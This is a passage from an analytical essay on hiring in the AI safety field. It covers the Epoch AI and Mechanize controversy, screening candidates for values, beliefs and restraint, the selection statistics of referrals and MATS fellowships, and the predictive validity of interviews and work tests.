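Many readers therefore took Epoch for a safety organisation, though its staff disagreed about the danger. Before the split, a forum user asked why people who feared AI were paying for research that could help investors and developers. Sevilla replied that he had set Epoch up partly to get clearer evidence on the risks, but had become more sceptical of them over the previous two years. His colleagues ranged from very worried to sceptical, and the most outspoken leaned towards scepticism. The managers had decided not to discuss risk in public because they disagreed about it, thought the evidence too weak to write about, and did not want to put off sceptical readers. He also said Epoch would accept some projects that plausibly sped AI up. One of these was FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

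In April 2025 Besiroglu announced that he was leaving Epoch with two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to start a company called Mechanize. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Barnett had already left and that the other two would stay for about another month. Mechanize planned to "enable the full automation of the economy" by building simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise and be graded. The company said on its website that workers worldwide are paid around $60 trillion a year.

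The announcement drew furious reactions. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Besiroglu that he was "a traitor", according to Dyos. Another critic took it as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to the development of frontier models. Epoch reposted the news and wished the founders luck, which some people read as approval. Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, wrote that he favoured somewhat faster AI development, partly because it might come in time to help his older relatives.

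Mechanize's founders thought the case for AI catastrophe was weak, and that automation would create enormous wealth which delay would deny to people alive now. Barnett had long argued this in public. Several commenters said the founders were acting on views they had never hidden, and one predicted that Mechanize would make no noticeable difference, since ambitious start-ups appear all the time and usually fail.

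Mechanize, which concentrated on software engineering, raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million, according to ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). Its investors include Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe. In May 2026 it released a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write an emulator from scratch for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console.

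In August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize to improve its own coding models. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) cites four people who estimated the deal's value at more than $1.5 billion. That is about $43 million for each of the company's roughly 35 people, though the price also covered technology. According to ifeng, the plan at that stage was for Mechanize to remain a separate company and keep its technology, while Google would get a non-exclusive licence and hire some of the staff. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that the hiring deal has since gone through and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile shows him at Google DeepMind from August.

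Google evidently thought that this team could improve its models. The price does not show how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result, because Google might otherwise have bought similar training environments from someone else or built them itself. It also does not show how much Epoch helped the founders. But anyone who cites the case as an example of negligible harm now has to explain why Google was willing to pay so much.

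### What Epoch's critics and defenders concluded

One critic concluded that safety organisations should choose their forecasters more carefully. People keep the abilities and connections they gain from a job when they leave, so an employer should consider what kind of person it is making more powerful. The critic also worried that safety researchers, who talk freely to forecasters, might stop doing so if forecasters use what they hear to start AI companies.

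An Epoch employee answered that this was a recipe for an intellectual bubble. If a forecasting organisation hires only people who expect dangerous AI soon, it will probably forecast dangerous AI soon, and its readers will have no way to tell whether the data or the hiring produced that answer. One of Mechanize's founders thought that AI able to match people across the board was 30 to 40 years away. A strict screen would have removed exactly this sort of dissent, whether or not he was right. (Shared beliefs across the whole field raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

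Stricter hiring would not have prevented much of what happened at Epoch. Besiroglu was associate director when Epoch was announced, so no hiring manager could have rejected him. Sevilla, by his own account, became more sceptical after Epoch was founded. An interview shows what a candidate believes at the time, and people who spend years studying AI ought to be able to change their minds.

Others blamed the funders, who in their view should have found out what Epoch's leaders wanted before paying them. They thought outsiders had assumed that Epoch shared the aims of the AI safety field because it did related work. Benchmarks and forecasts are as useful to people who want faster AI as to people who fear it, so funders can learn little about applicants' aims from the content of their proposals. This explanation fits the facts better than the advice to screen new staff, because Epoch's founders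 had the most influence over its direction, and funders were the only outsiders in a position to question them.

Even so, the funders may not have been deceived or disappointed. Sevilla said that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted evidence for its own view of how AI would develop, that its staff had praised Epoch's work on algorithmic progress, and that it left Epoch full control over what to publish. If it wanted good forecasts and got them, it received what it paid for. Smaller donors have a stronger complaint. Epoch's appeal in early 2023 sought money to last until September 2025, and some of them may have paid for work by an organisation whose leaders' views had since changed. One commenter suggested that an organisation in this position might owe its donors a refund, but acknowledged not knowing what Epoch had told them.

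Nobody in these discussions identified a promise that the three founders had broken. Some of their critics wanted a rule that people should not use what they learn in a safety job against the purpose of that job. A rule that broad would be awkward for the critics, because former OpenAI staff have used what they learned there to warn the public about the company, and most people in AI safety are glad they did.

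### Values, beliefs and restraint

The dispute was hard to settle partly because "value alignment" can mean three things. People may agree with an organisation about what matters, such as how much weight to give to future generations, or about the facts, such as how likely AI is to escape human control. Or they may be willing not to pursue a project that could do serious harm, whatever they expect to happen.

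Sevilla's statements show that someone's estimate of AI risk does not reveal their values. He put the chance that AI turns out badly for humanity at 15%, which is high by most people's standards, though he was more worried about a few people or companies gaining too much power than about a violent takeover by machines. Yet he wrote that he would refuse to wait 100 years even if waiting could reduce the 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He did not think the world really faced that choice. Someone who counted future generations equally could accept all his probabilities and still choose to wait, and more evidence about AI would not resolve that disagreement.

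Conversely, a candidate might care intensely about preventing extinction but think AI is unlikely to cause it. New evidence could change this person's mind, so an employer that needs a good engineer may be rejecting someone who would later share its concern about AI.

Restraint is a separate trait. A sceptical forecaster could accept that other people's fears might be justified and decline to start a company that those people consider dangerous. A firm believer in the risk might start one anyway, as critics say the founders of some frontier companies did. An employer that wants to reduce q should therefore care more about restraint than about belief. A forecasting body could recruit people who disagree about almost everything, as long as they accept some limits on what they do with the work. One critic of the split proposed roughly this. A sceptic replied that a rule strict enough to stop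 anyone founding a company would also put off independent-minded applicants, and so bring the bubble back.

### How to assess them, and how candidates can pretend

Past choices are the best evidence of values. Turning down a better-paid job, or spending a year of evenings on unpaid safety research, would make little sense for an applicant who didn't care about AI risk. An interviewer can also describe a conflict, such as one between an impressive publication and a dull but useful test, and ask when the applicant last faced something similar. But sacrifices are easier for people with savings and no dependants, so an employer who relies on such sacrifices as evidence will tend to hire the well-off.

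An interviewer can learn what candidates believe by asking them to explain the most likely route to a catastrophe, give the best objection to their own view and say what would change their mind. The answers show whether they have thought about the matter, and a thoughtful doubter may do better than a believer who repeats slogans. Written forecasts from previous years are even more informative, because the candidate made them before knowing about the vacancy.

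An employer looking for restraint might ask what the candidate would do with a training method that made models both safer and much more useful, and whom they would consult before publishing it. Former colleagues may remember whether the candidate ever dropped a project after someone raised a concern. The employer could also ask directly whether the candidate plans to start a company.

Candidates can fake concern about AI risk. The arguments are public, and an applicant can learn the vocabulary in a weekend. If interviewers favour candidates who give a high probability of catastrophe, candidates will soon learn to give one. A course in AI safety takes more effort, but that is still not much to do for a good job. The temptation to pretend has probably grown. Hardly anyone could gain by faking an interest in the field when it had a few dozen members, but a safety post now offers a decent salary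 and a possible route into a frontier company.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of 100 applicants really care about AI risk. An interview passes 45 of those 50, but also 30 of the other 50, because they have prepared well. Of the 75 who pass, 60% really care, compared with 50% of all applicants, and five sincere applicants have been turned away. A screen can therefore feel demanding to everyone involved and still be too weak to be worth using.

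Self-deception may be a bigger difficulty than outright lying. Some people care about AI risk but also want money or interesting work, and sincerely convince themselves that the attractive job is the useful one. One commenter on the Mechanize affair remarked that it is hard for people to tell whether they are doing this. It is also hard for outsiders to tell. After Sevilla had explained his views in public at some length, well-informed people, including a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, still disagreed about whether reducing existential risk was an important motive for him. An interviewer who has an hour with a nervous applicant will usually have less evidence than they did.

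Restraint is probably the easiest of the three to fake, because a candidate loses nothing by promising to give up a hypothetical fortune. Few candidates have ever faced a real offer of that kind. Lucrative offers also go mainly to people who think AI development is good, so an optimist in this field may have a financial reason not to change their mind.

### Which jobs need it

Employers already expect less knowledge of the field from an accountant than from someone who runs a fellowship. The expected-value formula suggests extending this practice, so that the requirement rises with the harm a person could do before anyone noticed. Most of an accountant's mistakes show up in an audit, and they have nothing to do with the accountant's opinion of AI. Someone who secures a model against theft can do enormous damage, but only by being careless or dishonest, so an employer should test for carelessness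 and dishonesty rather than beliefs about extinction. Junior engineers who run experiments designed by someone else make few unchecked choices, while research leads and grantmakers make many and founders make the most. A grantmaker's mistakes can affect dozens of other organisations.

Screening is hardest for forecasters and evaluators, because their results are valuable only if people who disagree with the employer can trust them. If everyone on a team believes that AI is dangerous, or everyone doubts it, that shared view may bias how they interpret ambiguous results. For these roles, an employer has good reason to want a mix of factual beliefs about AI risk, and to insist instead on honesty and agreed limits on what staff may do with confidential information.

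### Alternatives to screening

An employer can also lower the chance of harm after hiring someone. Suppose the organisation in the earlier example, with H at 200, hires without screening but reviews risky work closely enough to halve q from 0.20 to 0.10. It keeps the abler staff, so p stays at 0.30 and the expected value is 30 − 20 = +10, compared with +5 for screening. Review is the better choice if it costs less than 5. If each measure halves q independently, using both gives 25 − 10 = +15 before the cost of the review.

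Close supervision is the most direct form of control, but senior researchers have little time for it, and a manager who has to approve every experiment gains little by delegating the work. It works best for staff in their first months, when they need the help anyway.

Publication review takes less effort than screening every candidate. Before a paper, dataset or benchmark is released, a colleague reads it and judges whether it would do more to help developers build stronger models than to help anyone make them safe. The reviewer can stop individual mistakes, but not a policy that the whole leadership supports. Epoch's managers knew that FrontierMath might speed up AI and judged that the knowledge gained was worth that risk, so they would have approved the benchmark if they had reviewed it. Reviewers need to share the organisation's aim, but an organisation with a good review process can screen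 those few people strictly and relax the requirement for everybody else.

Supervision and review cannot constrain people who have left, so some critics of the Mechanize founders looked to contracts. A clause forbidding former staff to start an AI company would be hard to enforce. California, where Mechanize has its office, refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that stop employees from competing with a former employer. Such a clause would also deter good applicants, and would look inconsistent in a field that objected when OpenAI used contracts to silence departing staff. Narrower terms are more realistic. An organisation can keep ownership of its unpublished benchmarks and charge companies to use them. It can also require staff to keep other organisations' information confidential and, while still employed, to disclose any plan to start a company.

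Epoch's leaders decided its direction, and a funder or board can ask an organisation's leaders every year what they now believe about AI risk and which projects they would refuse. It can also fund particular studies instead of the whole organisation. Sevilla was candid when a stranger asked him, so asking him would have been enough to reveal the change. Shorter grants would make it easier to stop funding an organisation whose aims drift, but they would also make jobs less secure and give even more power to a handful of funders. A forecasting group that has to satisfy its funder every 12 months may become reluctant to publish a forecast the funder dislikes.

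## Networks, referrals and fellowships

AI safety employers can learn little about a stranger's motives or judgement from an hour's interview, so they prefer candidates whom someone they trust has already seen at work. Fellowships provide much of this evidence of how candidates work, and for many newcomers, getting a place on one is now the most competitive step.

### Contacts for doing a job and contacts for getting it

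Some staff need contacts to do their work. A policy adviser has to know which congressional aide will read a memo, and an evaluator has to know whom to ask for access to a frontier company's model. Researchers also benefit from contacts. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that people in the field say many things in conversation that they never publish, sometimes because their honest views would look bad in public. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours' survey advised job hunters to attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington.

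Employers also use contacts to find and check candidates. These contacts only provide information and do not make anyone better at running experiments. Employers can reasonably expect a lobbyist to know legislators, but those who expect a research engineer to know the right people may be confusing being well known with being good at the job. The two are easy to confuse because the same experience often provides both. For example, someone who spends three months on a fellowship in Berkeley leaves with a mentor's reference and many acquaintances.

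### Why an endorsement counts for more than a paper

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 put most weight on having worked directly with a candidate, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation. They found both far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. They had little time to supervise, so they mainly needed to know whether a person could work unsupervised. A paper is poor evidence of that, because it usually has several authors and readers can't tell who chose the question, who caught mistakes, or how often a supervisor stepped in.

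An endorsement is useful only if the employer knows the endorser's standards. Interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A mentor who has supervised dozens of fellows can compare a candidate with the others, and the employer may already have hired some of them on that mentor's recommendation.

Relying on referrals puts able people at a disadvantage if their managers are unknown in the field. Their most practical remedy is to join a programme where a known researcher will see them work.

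### From a first course to a job

A software engineer who reads about AI risk and decides to change career might take an evening BlueDot course, then join a part-time remote project through SPAR, which pairs beginners with mentors. She may learn a lot from these steps, but listing them on an application will not help her much. In MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed predicted whom mentors would want barely better than a coin toss.

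Next she applies to MATS. The first form takes one or two hours, and later stages can include reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an unusually heavy case, with 31 hours of work and nine interviews in one week. If MATS turns her down, she can try again. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*. Most of that difference arose before mentors saw the applications.

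MATS fellows work full time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentors for at least an hour a week, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. They can then apply to continue for another six to 12 months, and about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts were accepted. In 2024, MATS based that decision on the mentor's endorsement, a research plan and the fellow's success in finding outside funding. By the end of an extension, the mentor knows the fellow's work well enough to recommend them in detail or hire them. Employers who run their own fellowships can also hire people whose work they have observed. Over 40% of the first cohort of Anthropic's fellows joined the company full time, according to an unofficial copy of its programme page, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*.

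Kidd took an early version of this route. He told Haimes that the organisers of the five-person MATS pilot chose its participants from the course that later became BlueDot. He travelled to Berkeley, advised the organisers on improving the programme, and was soon helping to run it. Other people enter the field without the fellowship. One member of MATS's staff spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, then changed career in 2025 after a BlueDot course and another programme, AI Safety Camp.

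### How MATS selects people

MATS is the best-documented of these fellowships. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest cohort so far, and is moving to three cohorts a year. For winter 2027 it offers fellows $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel.

In summer 2022, the first time anyone could apply, MATS accepted 33% of applicants. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage, according to figures Kidd gave in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. More recent figures come from MATS (2026), unsigned working analyses dated 10 May and hosted outside MATS's own website. The text sometimes contradicts the tables, so the tables are the better guide. The table below follows the summer 2026 applicants, using MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

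| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Attracted a mentor's interest, usually a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The long fall in the acceptance rate may therefore have stopped, though the figures for 2025 and 2026 may not count applicants in the same way. In any case a low rate is weak evidence of high standards, because wider advertising lowers it too. (Whether recent cohorts are better or worse than early ones is a matter of dispute.)

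A language model does the first screening and then scores the remaining applications. For experimental research, the largest track, the score is

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplies the research part of an applicant's score by 1 if their experience closely matches the projects they want, by 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it is distant. If each part were marked out of ten, a brilliant researcher from a distant field would lose two points out of ten before any mentor read the application.

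Applicants also put the risks from AI in order, and MATS measures how closely their order matches a reference order. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth with the closest match and 3.8% of those in the fifth with the weakest. A close match may simply reflect time spent studying the subject, but applicants could also learn which order to give.

MATS chooses its mentors through what Kidd calls a "chain of trust". He does not think he can judge every line of research himself, so about 30 expert advisers assess the prospective mentors, and the mentors then choose the fellows. Competition among mentors was already strong in winter 2024–25, when 87 of them asked for 223 fellows and MATS expected to take 80. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to be mentors for summer 2026 and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. However, the programme has 100 mentors, which implies a rejection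 rate closer to 64%, unless some of them joined without applying separately.

Kidd modelled the advisory panel on the experts whom Coefficient Giving, MATS's main early funder, consulted about its grants. The same small group can therefore influence which research gets money, who becomes a mentor and, through the mentors, which newcomers get a trusted reference. If its members undervalue a line of research, few fellows will be able to train in it. MATS at first kept the advisers' names private, hoping for more honest ratings, but later published some of the names.

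### Whether references predict good work

MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that 250 applicants (11%) in summer 2026 named at least one referee from an AI safety organisation. Mentors ranked 19.6% of them, compared with 7.2% of other applicants. Still, about three-quarters of ranked applicants had no such referee.

Much of the advantage of having a referee in the field probably comes from experience, since applicants with such a referee have usually worked in the field. Among applicants for experimental research who reached the mentors' review, having such a referee only weakly predicted who would be ranked. If you picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random and guessed that the one with the referee was ranked, tossing a coin when both or neither had one, you would be right about 57% of the time.

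MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares mentors' ratings of 86 fellows in the previous cohort. The 32 with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, adding this information about referees to the reviewers' scores did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the rest, but the samples are too small to support strong conclusions from either difference.

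These results do not show that references are useless, because only people who were admitted have ratings. If a good reference gets someone in despite a weaker application, admitted fellows with references should perform about as well as those without, and they roughly do. The data also record only where a referee worked, while the hiring managers cared about what a particular referee said.

Application forms are not much better at predicting performance. In three cohorts, the information in them explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings, again only among applicants who were accepted. These figures give some support to employers who insist on seeing someone work.

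Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models, selects fellows through a separate process that includes a training period. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* identified 23 of his trainees among the summer 2026 applicants. Mentors ranked five of the nine who passed MATS's central screen and eight of the 14 who failed it. Nanda seems to have trusted his own observation over the application forms. He may have seen ability that the screen missed, or he may have favoured people he knew. The fellows' ratings might help show which, but the analysis was finished before the programme began.

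### Referral hiring in other industries

Economists have better data from large companies on referrals. In *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (2015), Burks, Cowgill, Hoffman and colleagues used personnel records from nine firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants had similar measured skills to other applicants, but were more likely to be hired and more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were much less likely to quit. They were no more productive on most measures, but referred truck drivers had fewer accidents and referred high-technology workers produced more patents.

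Where Burks and colleagues could calculate profits, firms made more from referred workers, mainly because those workers stayed longer and cost less to recruit. A safety organisation would value the lower turnover, since each departure wastes months of supervision. The results for accidents and patents may matter more, because these organisations also care about rare mistakes and rare discoveries. But the findings probably apply more to informal tips in AI safety than to mentors' references, because a MATS mentor has supervised the person for months, whereas an employee who recommends a friend for a call-centre job may never have worked with that friend.

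Referrals also reproduce the existing workforce. In a 2013 working paper from the same project, Burks and colleagues found that workers referred people like themselves in behaviour as well as background, so that unsafe workers tended to refer other unsafe workers. To see how strong the effect can be, suppose 80% of an organisation's staff come from one social circle, and everyone recommends somebody from their own side of the divide nine times in ten. The share of recommended candidates from that circle will be

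0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If half of the qualified candidates belong to the existing network, they will get about three-quarters of the jobs when organisations hire by recommendation, even if nobody means to exclude anyone.

### What placement rates prove

MATS said in an advertisement on DMANET (2026), a mailing list for mathematicians and computer scientists, that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active AI safety start-ups.

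The figures for recent cohorts are harder to trust. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and 123 replied. The results put 94% of the 18 people in the most recent group at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier company. Both can be true only if almost everyone counts in both categories, and the accompanying summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more for AI safety organisations. Many of this group had only just finished the fellowship, or may not have finished it. According to the analysis, successful alumni were also more likely to reply.

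An earlier survey, in 2024, was answered by 72 alumni, or 46% of those from the first four cohorts. Of these, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, a much weaker result than having a job. MATS also disclosed that three alumni described themselves as working on AI capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic.

None of these figures shows what the alumni would have done without MATS. Suppose 80 out of 100 alumni work in the field. If 65 would have done so anyway, MATS added 15 people, and if only 30 would have, it added 50. The advertised rate is 80% in both cases. Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the strongest people it can find, not those it would help most. With that policy, many alumni would find good jobs even if the fellowship taught them nothing.

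Other fellowships also lack a comparison group. The Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley surveyed its former postdoctoral fellows and called the counterfactual the most difficult issue in evaluating impact (MSRI's *PD Long Term Follow Up Survey Report* (2019)). MATS could better estimate its effect by following the people on its waiting list who never got a place. In summer 2026 it put 63 people on that list, each ranked by at least one mentor. If 70% of those who never got a place were in AI safety jobs two years later, compared with 80% of the fellows, the fellowship could account for at most about ten percentage points of its placement rate. The true effect might be smaller, since mentors had preferred the people who got offers.

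Even that comparison would not measure the effect on the field. If a shortage of supervisors limits the number of junior jobs, a fellow who gets one takes it from another candidate, and the field gains only the difference in what the two would contribute. Fellowships add more when their alumni become supervisors or start organisations that hire others.

MATS alumni credit both training and connections. In the 2025 survey, which allowed more than one answer, 32 said MATS had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. A stronger CV may help an alumna beat other applicants, which benefits her more than the field.

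### Policy fellowships

The Talos fellowship prepares people for AI policy jobs in Europe, and the Horizon fellowship places people in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours listed Talos second among the programmes they recommended, just ahead of MATS.

A MATS mentor usually belongs to the AI safety field and can judge a fellow's research. A host in a congressional office may know little about AI but can tell a future employer whether the fellow writes clearly, keeps confidences and gets on with people from the other party. The next employer also hires the fellow partly for the contacts made in that office. Unlike research skill, those contacts can lose value after an election, so a policy fellow's advantage may not last as long as a research fellow's.

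### Shared offices and access to funders

In Berkeley and London, staff of several organisations share offices with fellows and independent researchers. The best known of these offices are Constellation and FAR Labs in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). Grantmakers visit them often, according to *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd also says there that he would probably have struggled to make the connections MATS needed to grow without a workshop that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, held in the winter of 2021–22.

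Grantmakers have little time for each application, so it helps if they have already met the applicant. Whether a fellow stayed in research could also depend on funding. The 2024 MATS extension generally required a grant from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker. Of the 36 fellows MATS accepted, 45% worked from LISA, 11% from FAR Labs and the rest remotely.

Kidd advises anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job to move to the San Francisco Bay Area. He told Haimes that even if he met all 300 participants in a remote programme, they would make far fewer connections than if they came to the Bay and met 1,000 people each. Haimes, who lives in Colorado and doesn't want to move, objected that the field persuades people everywhere to work on the problem and then cannot support many of them. Kidd agreed that the cost of moving was a difficulty and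 suggested a three-month fellowship instead.

Moving does not guarantee a job either. Kidd, who helped to found LISA, says that many people came to the Bay Area in the summer of 2022 and very few found work. The evidence that these offices matter comes mainly from people who did well in them, and who had often impressed somebody before they got a desk. A funder could learn more by comparing its grants to people inside and outside the offices whose proposals scored similarly with reviewers who did not know the applicants' names.

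### Proposed repairs

The hiring managers who spoke to MATS wanted every fellow to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Fellows could show it to employers who had never met the mentor.

MATS sends applicants' referees a form with its own questions, and its mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment (MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*). As far as its publications show, MATS uses these ratings to check how well it selects fellows and does not give them to employers.

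Sharing the ratings might help less than the hiring managers hope. A single overall grade accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in the four scores, according to MATS, apparently because mentors who like a fellow's work tend to mark everything up. Mentors would also have a reason to be generous if a low mark could keep a fellow from getting a job, and the evaluations could become as uninformative as professors' letters. Employers could guard against this by asking for each mentor's past ratings to see whether an 8 was rare.

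Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. The MATS extension partly addresses this. Other interviewees wanted four-week trials so they could see more people. MATS has also added a base in Washington, though governance employers had asked for placements in government.

Kidd has tried to give newcomers more places to demonstrate their work. He told Haimes that MATS had turned away at least 100 mentors who were good enough to supervise, and that he had passed their names to as many other programmes as he could find. If those programmes take on these mentors, more beginners, including some who cannot move to Berkeley or London, will get a reference that employers recognise.

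## Tests, interviews and trial periods

Many good candidates have never worked with anyone an AI safety employer trusts. Their usual route to a job is an open hiring round, in which anyone can apply and the employer narrows the field in stages. A typical round starts with an application form, followed by a work test, an interview, reference checks and sometimes a trial period. The later stages cost more per person, so employers use them on fewer people.

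### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, advertised for generalist research analysts who could, among other things, evaluate its past grants and examine the reasoning behind its choice of causes. Muehlhauser (2019), who led the recruitment round, describes it frankly in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*.

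Applicants to Open Philanthropy sent in a CV. Those who passed did three paid work tests at home, then an interview, usually by video or phone, and finally a three-month trial in person. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share the organisation's aims. Muehlhauser counts 58 top performers on the tests, 17 people invited to a trial and 12 who took part. Open Philanthropy hired four of the 12, plus one person whose test results were so good that it waived the trial. It called the process a full-year effort.

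Muehlhauser says that even after all these tests, Open Philanthropy usually couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. He blames this partly on the tests and partly on the job. Much of the work was new to the organisation, so it had no finished examples to show people and no settled idea of what a good result looked like. Trialists were unsure how their work would be judged and found the three months more stressful than the organisers had expected.

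He concluded that there were many good applicants but that Open Philanthropy was poor at assessing them and putting them to work. He suspected that several rejected applicants could have excelled there. Open Philanthropy began writing training materials, paid a few people to help try out new tests, and planned to run fewer trials, each designed around the candidate. A young AI safety organisation that is still working out what its researchers should do can expect the same trouble assessing applicants and putting them to work.

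### How well each method predicts performance

Psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. At 0 the scores are useless, and at 1 they predict performance perfectly. With a validity of 0.4, candidates who score one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of candidates, will on average perform 0.4 standard deviations above average.

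For two decades the standard validity estimates came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found many of them much too high. Both sets of estimates in the table come from a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Validity varies between workplaces, and in about one in ten it should fall below the "low end" figure. The last column converts the 2022 estimate into the chance that, of two random candidates, the one who scores higher is also the better worker, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

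| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Low end | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer marks the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is an ordinary conversation, and it predicts job performance only slightly better than chance. Structured interviews have the highest average validity (correlation with job performance), but the validity of work tests varies less between workplaces, so an employer that can't check its own results has little reason to prefer one to the other. Using several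 methods together helps. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47 across all combinations of five common methods.

The old figures were too high because of a statistical correction. If a company hires only people who score above 80 on a test, its employees' scores will hardly differ and will correlate only weakly with performance, even if the test separated good applicants from bad ones. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. They based the size of the adjustment on studies that tested applicants and followed those who got the job. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the company had chosen in some other way and whose scores still varied widely, so the adjustment was far too large for those studies. Sackett and colleagues made no adjustment where they had no sound basis for one. Some specialists object that this makes the new estimates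 too low.

These figures may not carry over to AI safety research. Such studies usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor can soon see whether a salesperson sells. A research direction may take years to prove right or wrong, and in the meantime a supervisor who shares a researcher's mistaken assumptions will rate the work highly. Validity also describes how scores correlate with performance across all candidates, which doesn't show whether a test can identify the one person in a hundred who will open up a new field, or the one who will do serious harm.

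### Twenty referrals or 500 strangers

An employer can use validity to compare a few recommended candidates with a crowd of unknown ones. If it picks the top scorer out of n candidates, then

expected quality ≈ validity × expected maximum of n standard normal draws

The expected maximum is how far the best of n scores typically lies above the average, which is 1.87 standard deviations for 20 candidates and 3.04 for 500. Multiplying it by validity allows for the luck in any top score. The result is in standard deviations above the average of that pool.

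Suppose people whom the employer trusts have recommended 20 candidates, and what they know about the candidates raises the validity of the employer's judgement to 0.6. The chosen candidate will be about 0.6 × 1.87, or 1.1 standard deviations above the average of the referred pool. If the employer instead advertises and judges 500 applicants with a validity of 0.4, the larger pool makes up for the weaker information, and the chosen candidate will be about 0.4 × 3.04, or 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the open pool.

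However, the two pools may have different averages. If referred candidates are 0.3 standard deviations better on average, the best of them is at 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the open round. An advantage of only 0.1 would make the two equal.

The answer depends just as much on the quality of the testing. If the employer judged the 500 by their forms alone, with a validity of perhaps 0.2, the chosen candidate would be only 0.6 above average. Raising the validity to 0.5 would increase that to 1.5, enough to beat the referred pool despite that pool's initial advantage of 0.3. Attracting another 500 applicants at the original validity of 0.4 would add less than 0.1. An employer with a spare month should therefore work on improving the test before advertising.

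There is little evidence on how large a head start insiders have. Of the 58 applicants who did best on Open Philanthropy's tests, 90% had heard of the job through several sources in the organisation's existing networks, and none came from cold outreach. But Muehlhauser doesn't report what share of all applicants came through those networks, and he thought one of the tests favoured people who already knew certain ideas, which would have helped insiders.

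A more recent case, by contrast, gives no sign that referred candidates were much better, though it has too few finalists to prove much. Mieux Donner is a small French charity that encourages people to give to highly effective causes. It does not work on AI, but its *From job posting to hire* gives unusually full figures for its 2026 round. Two of the 60 applicants from a specialist French job board met the charity's standard, as did two of the 237 who came through outreach, referrals or channels it couldn't identify.

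The two approaches also combine well, since an employer can encourage people it knows of to apply and then give them the same tests as everyone else. Open Philanthropy thought that 26% of its 58 best performers might not have applied without personal encouragement.

### Forms and CVs

The application form measures what candidates have done and how well they write about it, and it takes little time to assess. Mieux Donner spent about five minutes on each of its 424 applications and passed 189 of them. Of the 163 people who then did its practical tasks, 27 passed. Nine reached the final interview, and the charity hired three of the four who met its standard. The round took about 160 hours of staff time.

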